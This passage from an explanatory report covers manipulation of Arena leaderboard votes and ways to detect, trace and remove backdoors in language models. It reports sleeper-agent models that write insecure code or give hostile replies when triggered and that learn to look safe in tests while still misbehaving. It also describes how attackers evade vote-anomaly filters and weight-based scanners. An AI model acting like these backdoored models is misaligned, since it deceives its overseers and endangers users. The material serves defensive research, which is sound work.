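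**Detecting unusual voting.** Huang and colleagues' test flags users whose votes look more unusual than 99% of honest records, so it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters. It would probably flag people with uncommon needs more often than others. An attacker can avoid the test by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. Publishing slightly altered ratings would expose attackers who do this, but it would also make the public ranking less accurate. In the simulations by Min and colleagues, making about 20% of votes look normal cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

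Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since September 2025 the site has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. It does not report how many honest users this affects.

Discarding votes for models expected to lose based on their ratings is a poor defence because it also removes honest votes. If a model wins 75% of honest votes against another, a filter that removes any upset with an expected chance below 30% deletes all its losses, so the model appears to win every time. Even with that filter, the strongest attack by Min and colleagues moved its target model up six places.

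**Hiding identity.** Discarding votes when an answer names its model also removes honest votes where the name came up by chance, and it doesn't stop attackers from using a classifier to recognise a model by its style. Rewriting every answer in one style would make recognition harder, but voters could no longer judge how the models write.

Publishing confidence intervals with the ratings requires nothing extra from voters and makes it less rewarding to gain a single place by a few points. Readers have to accept that the ranking often can't separate neighbouring models. The intervals are also valid only if the votes are honest, and thousands of false votes would narrow the interval around a wrong rating.

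Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They also suggest giving groups of prompts, such as languages, equal weight, which stops an attacker from flooding the ranking with votes in one language. But each vote in a rare language would count for much more than one in English, so a few false votes there could do more damage.

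**Equal rules for private trials.** Letting everyone test privately is not enough to make the trials equal, because large companies have more variants to enter. A low limit on variants would give voters fewer unreleased models to try, but they would also spend less effort judging models that are never released. This matters because Arena's rules allow up to 80% of battles to include an unreleased model.

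Rating a released model only on votes cast after its release would remove the advantage of a lucky private score, though voters would wait longer for a reliable rating. Arena can do this, as it showed in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards.

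## Finding the cause and repairing the model

Arena can recalculate a model's scores because it stores each vote separately. In a trained model, every training example has adjusted the same parameters, so developers can't simply subtract the effect of the bad ones. They have to work out what happened, then train the damage away or go back to a version without it.

### What to save beforehand

An investigation consists mostly of comparisons with an earlier state, so the developer needs to have saved that state. For each release, this means:

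- the exact training data, so that an investigator can list what changed;
- the source of each item, including the account or supplier;
- the settings, random seeds and order of the examples, so that the developer can repeat the training;
- checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training;
- the version of the scorer, including any LLM judge, its instructions and the answer key.

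At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model with 5 billion parameters takes about 10 gigabytes, so a hundred checkpoints take about one terabyte. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's running values, which take several times more space than the parameters.

### Reproducing the problem

Suppose a customer reports that the imagined assistant for administrators downloaded and ran a script nobody had asked for. The investigator first saves the full request, every page and file the assistant read, and the model's version and settings, then reruns the request. If the fault appears in one out of ten attempts, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of showing it at least once.

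Next, the investigator deletes parts of the input one at a time until only those needed to cause the fault remain. If all that remains is a web page containing a command that other models also obey, the likely cause is prompt injection. If the page contains only an odd string that a model trained on other data ignores, a backdoor is more likely.

When a test score drops between two releases, rescoring the old model with the new scorer shows how much of the drop comes from any change in the scorer. For example, if the score drops from 81% to 74% and the new scorer gives the old model 75%, the scorer accounts for six of the seven points. Retraining with a few different seeds then shows whether the remaining point is within normal variation.

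Even a real fault in the model may be an accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It found that models often develop exploitable weaknesses, or "natural trojans", on their own by learning shortcuts. The data and its sources are therefore better evidence of an attack than the model's behaviour. Signs of an attack include the same rare phrase on unrelated sites, or several accounts that opened in the same week and gave the same answers.

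The developer should limit the harm without waiting for a full explanation. It can stop the assistant from running downloaded files, return users to the previous version, pause training on new data and keep an untouched copy of the faulty model.

Blocking only the exact trigger is a weaker measure, because similar triggers may also work, as in the preference-tuning experiments. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, one of the five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even substitute words absent from the original trigger could produce harmful answers.

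### Searching for the trigger or the planted answer

A company that downloads a model may want to find a backdoor before any user does. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works because models tend to memorise the poisoned examples used to fine-tune them.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and places each one before ordinary prompts. It then checks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model writes without the string.

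According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. The scanner may also fail if the model has not memorised enough of the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

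*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. Trying every seven-token answer from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take about 3 × 10³¹ trials, so BAIT tries each token only as the first token of the answer to about 20 ordinary prompts. This can work because training on a fixed answer links its tokens so strongly that the model tends to produce the rest after the first, even without the trigger. BAIT flags the model if it continues in the same way whatever the prompt.

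BAIT needs the model's probabilities for each next token, and it mainly targets backdoors that always give the same answer. Scanners that look for a fixed string can also miss triggers based on a topic or style, and *Lethe* (2025) describes other triggers that work only when several words appear in different parts of the prompt.

Knowing the harmful behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2023 competition in which recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding some other input that produced the harmful output. Finding such an input therefore doesn't prove that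 anyone planted a backdoor.

### Internal activity and clean reference models

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal values the model computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. AUROC (also written ROC-AUC) is the chance that the detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. The probes worked even when their training examples did not contain the backdoor's trigger. But a probe can detect misbehaviour only when something triggers it, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking one before release.

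*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and a backdoor that switched their output to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the language switch, so turning them off may not stop the behaviour.

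Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model with a clean one. They first fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts related to the trigger tend to rank highest, even if none contains the trigger.

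The researchers measured the ranking with a score that reaches 1 when all the relevant prompts come first. Across eight backdoored models, the score ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. They had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so an investigator whose prompts cover fewer subjects could do worse.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that compares parameters without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then looks for a token that stands out more than it does in five clean fine-tuned versions. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

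Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method by adding a penalty during training that keeps the trigger's score low. In tests on two trigger designs, the method did not rank a trigger token first at any penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time.

Defenders can also check small add-ons made with LoRA for poisoning by scanning their parameters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on known clean and poisoned add-ons, which then sorted unseen ones without error. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that the size of the parameter changes alone separated clean add-ons from poisoned ones in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But Khilar cites other work in which this kind of detection fell from an AUROC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion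 parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

| Method | Models tested | Detection | False alarms | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with fixed answers | 0 of 13 | Model files |
| Shen and colleagues | 153 language models | Average AUROC of 0.98 | Depends on the threshold | About 20 clean prompts and token probabilities |
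| Haselhorst and colleagues | Mostly about 7 billion parameters | Ranking score of 0.40–0.91 | No rate, because it ranks prompts | Activations, a clean model and ordinary prompts |
| Khilar | About 0.4 billion parameters | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 in a separate test | The original model and clean fine-tuned versions |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | LoRA add-ons for models with 2–3 billion parameters | 100% accuracy | None | Labelled clean and poisoned add-ons |

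These results are hard to compare because each method faced different backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that analysing parameters works best on small models and is much less effective on large ones. Searching for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, but it takes much more computing. None of these methods can prove a model clean, because a dishonest trainer can provably plant undetectable backdoors.

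### What an alarm means

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. A company runs it on 1,000 downloaded models, five of which are poisoned. On average, it flags 4.75 of the poisoned models and 19.9 of the 995 clean ones, so only about five of the roughly 25 alarms are real.

In general, if a share *p* of the models is poisoned, and the scanner has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that an alarm is real is

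*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For the 1,000 models, this gives a 19% chance that a flagged model is poisoned. An investigator who has already seen suspicious behaviour might start with a 50% chance that the model is poisoned. The same alarm raises that chance to 98%, while a clean result lowers it to about 5%.

A second scanner could cut the 20 false alarms to fewer than one, if it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first scanner's. Two scanners that look for similar signs will often make the same mistakes, so the company should choose one that works differently.

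The false-alarm rate may be uncertain. A scanner that raised no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true rate as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a scan of the 1,000 models would raise about 200 false alarms. Before relying on a scanner for mass screening, a company should test it on several hundred models it has good reason to think are clean.

### Tracing the behaviour to training data

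If the fault is in the model, saved checkpoints can show when it appeared. A binary search, which tests the middle checkpoint and then repeats on the half that contains the change, narrows 64 checkpoints to one interval in six tests. The record of the training order then shows which documents the model saw in that interval. For a model trained on 100 million documents, that leaves about 1.6 million to check.

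The search can miss a backdoor that stays hidden until fine-tuning, as happened in the tool-use experiments, so the investigator should give each checkpoint the same fine-tuning before testing it. The search can also miss poison in earlier intervals, because a backdoor can build up gradually. Searching the whole dataset for the suspected trigger, or for other items from the same source, can find the remaining poison.

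Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were removed, without retraining the model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes the basic idea, which is to calculate the effect of giving that example slightly more weight. For an example *z* and an output *f*, such as the log-probability of the harmful answer, the usual formula is

I(*z*, *f*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

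Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the example *z*, and ∇*f* is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. *H* is the rate at which the gradient of the whole training loss changes with the parameters. With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes the output by roughly −I/*n*.

The simplest case is a model whose only parameter is the average of ten numbers. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 15, that number's influence is 10, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the average by 1. The actual drop is 1.11. The estimate is close because removing one number changes the average only a little, but it can be much less accurate when a large group of examples is removed or the model is complicated.

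The calculation is also enormous for a language model. If the model has 5 billion parameters, *H* has 2.5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and storing one gradient for each of 100 million documents would take about a billion gigabytes. According to *IF-GUIDE*, most faster approximations still don't scale to modern language models or need more storage than a typical academic group can afford. Influence estimates can also miss poison that the model has learned very well, because the poison's gradient is close to zero.

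Influence estimates are therefore more practical for ranking a shortlist of suspect examples. To confirm the result, the developer retrains without those examples and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The imagined company can afford to retrain on its 10,000 fine-tuning pairs, but it may not be able to afford a full pretraining run. It could find a single culprit among its 30 contractors in about five rounds by leaving out the data from half of the remaining suspects each time. This could fail if several contractors took part, because each half might still contain enough poison to plant the backdoor.

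### Further training and removal

The simplest repair is more training on clean data. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this can fail badly on "sleeper agents", models they had deliberately trained to have backdoors. One trigger was the year stated in the model's instructions, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). When triggered, some models wrote insecure code and others gave a fixed hostile reply.

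*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human preferences and adversarial training. Adversarial training means finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to misbehave on them. In some cases, this training taught the models to recognise their real triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when triggered.

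A developer should scan an untouched copy of the model before trying to repair it. Scanners can often use an approximate trigger, but adversarial training may remove the model's response to approximate triggers while leaving its response to the real one.

Further training has sometimes repaired a poisoned model. In the 250-document study, clean examples nearly erased a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning, and training against a known trigger worked quickly. It therefore makes sense to look for the trigger first, since clean examples that don't contain it may never contradict the hidden behaviour.

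Newer methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead of its input text to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) adds known backdoors to the damaged model. This moves the unknown backdoor's internal representation closer to those of the known ones, and further fine-tuning then restores normal answers when any of the backdoors is triggered. The method cut the average attack success rate to 4.41%.

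A 4.41% success rate may still be too high for an assistant that runs commands. If triggered attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts.

Deleting the part of the model where a scanner finds the trigger may do even less. Khilar restored every scanned parameter to its original value, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scanner had found a trace of the trigger, not the parameters that the behaviour depended on. In *LLM Forensics*, turning off selected features suppressed the language switch, but the researchers knew the trigger and could use it to choose the features. Reese and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

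### Going back or starting again

A developer can remove a backdoor without finding it inside the model by returning to an earlier checkpoint. This works if the checkpoint predates the poison, and it is fast if the old version is ready to run. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 to fix its flattery. Users lose any improvements made after the checkpoint until the developer retrains on cleaned data.

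A rollback is most useful for poison that entered late in training, such as bad fine-tuning pairs or user votes. If 250 poisoned web pages are scattered at random through pretraining, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so going back to a checkpoint before that point saves almost none of the training. After 30% of the run, the model would have seen about 75 of the pages, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor in the earlier study. Resuming from there with clean data might be enough to prevent the backdoor, but would still require repeating 70% of the training.

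Full retraining on clean data is the most dependable repair. The control models in poisoning experiments are indirect evidence that it works. For example, the clean models in the tool-use study never produced the attacker's command. But full retraining is also the most expensive option, and the developer has to find nearly all the poison first. Removing 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250, which could be enough to plant the backdoor again.

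For the imagined company, the best choice depends on where the poisoned data came from. If it came from a contractor, the company can fine-tune the pretrained model again without that contractor's pairs. If it came from web pages, the company could try targeted removal and keep the assistant's permissions restricted while it decides whether to pay for another pretraining run.

### Testing the repair

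The developer should try many times to reproduce the original failure, then test shortened triggers, similar words and new prompts on the same subject. If none of 300 attempts fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The developer should also search again for failures that the repair did not target, and run the usual accuracy checks for each group of users.

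If the repaired model passes, the company can release it to a small group first and keep recording the assistant's actions. The company should also close the route the attacker used before collecting more data. Otherwise, the next crawl or round of feedback could bring back the same poisoned data.
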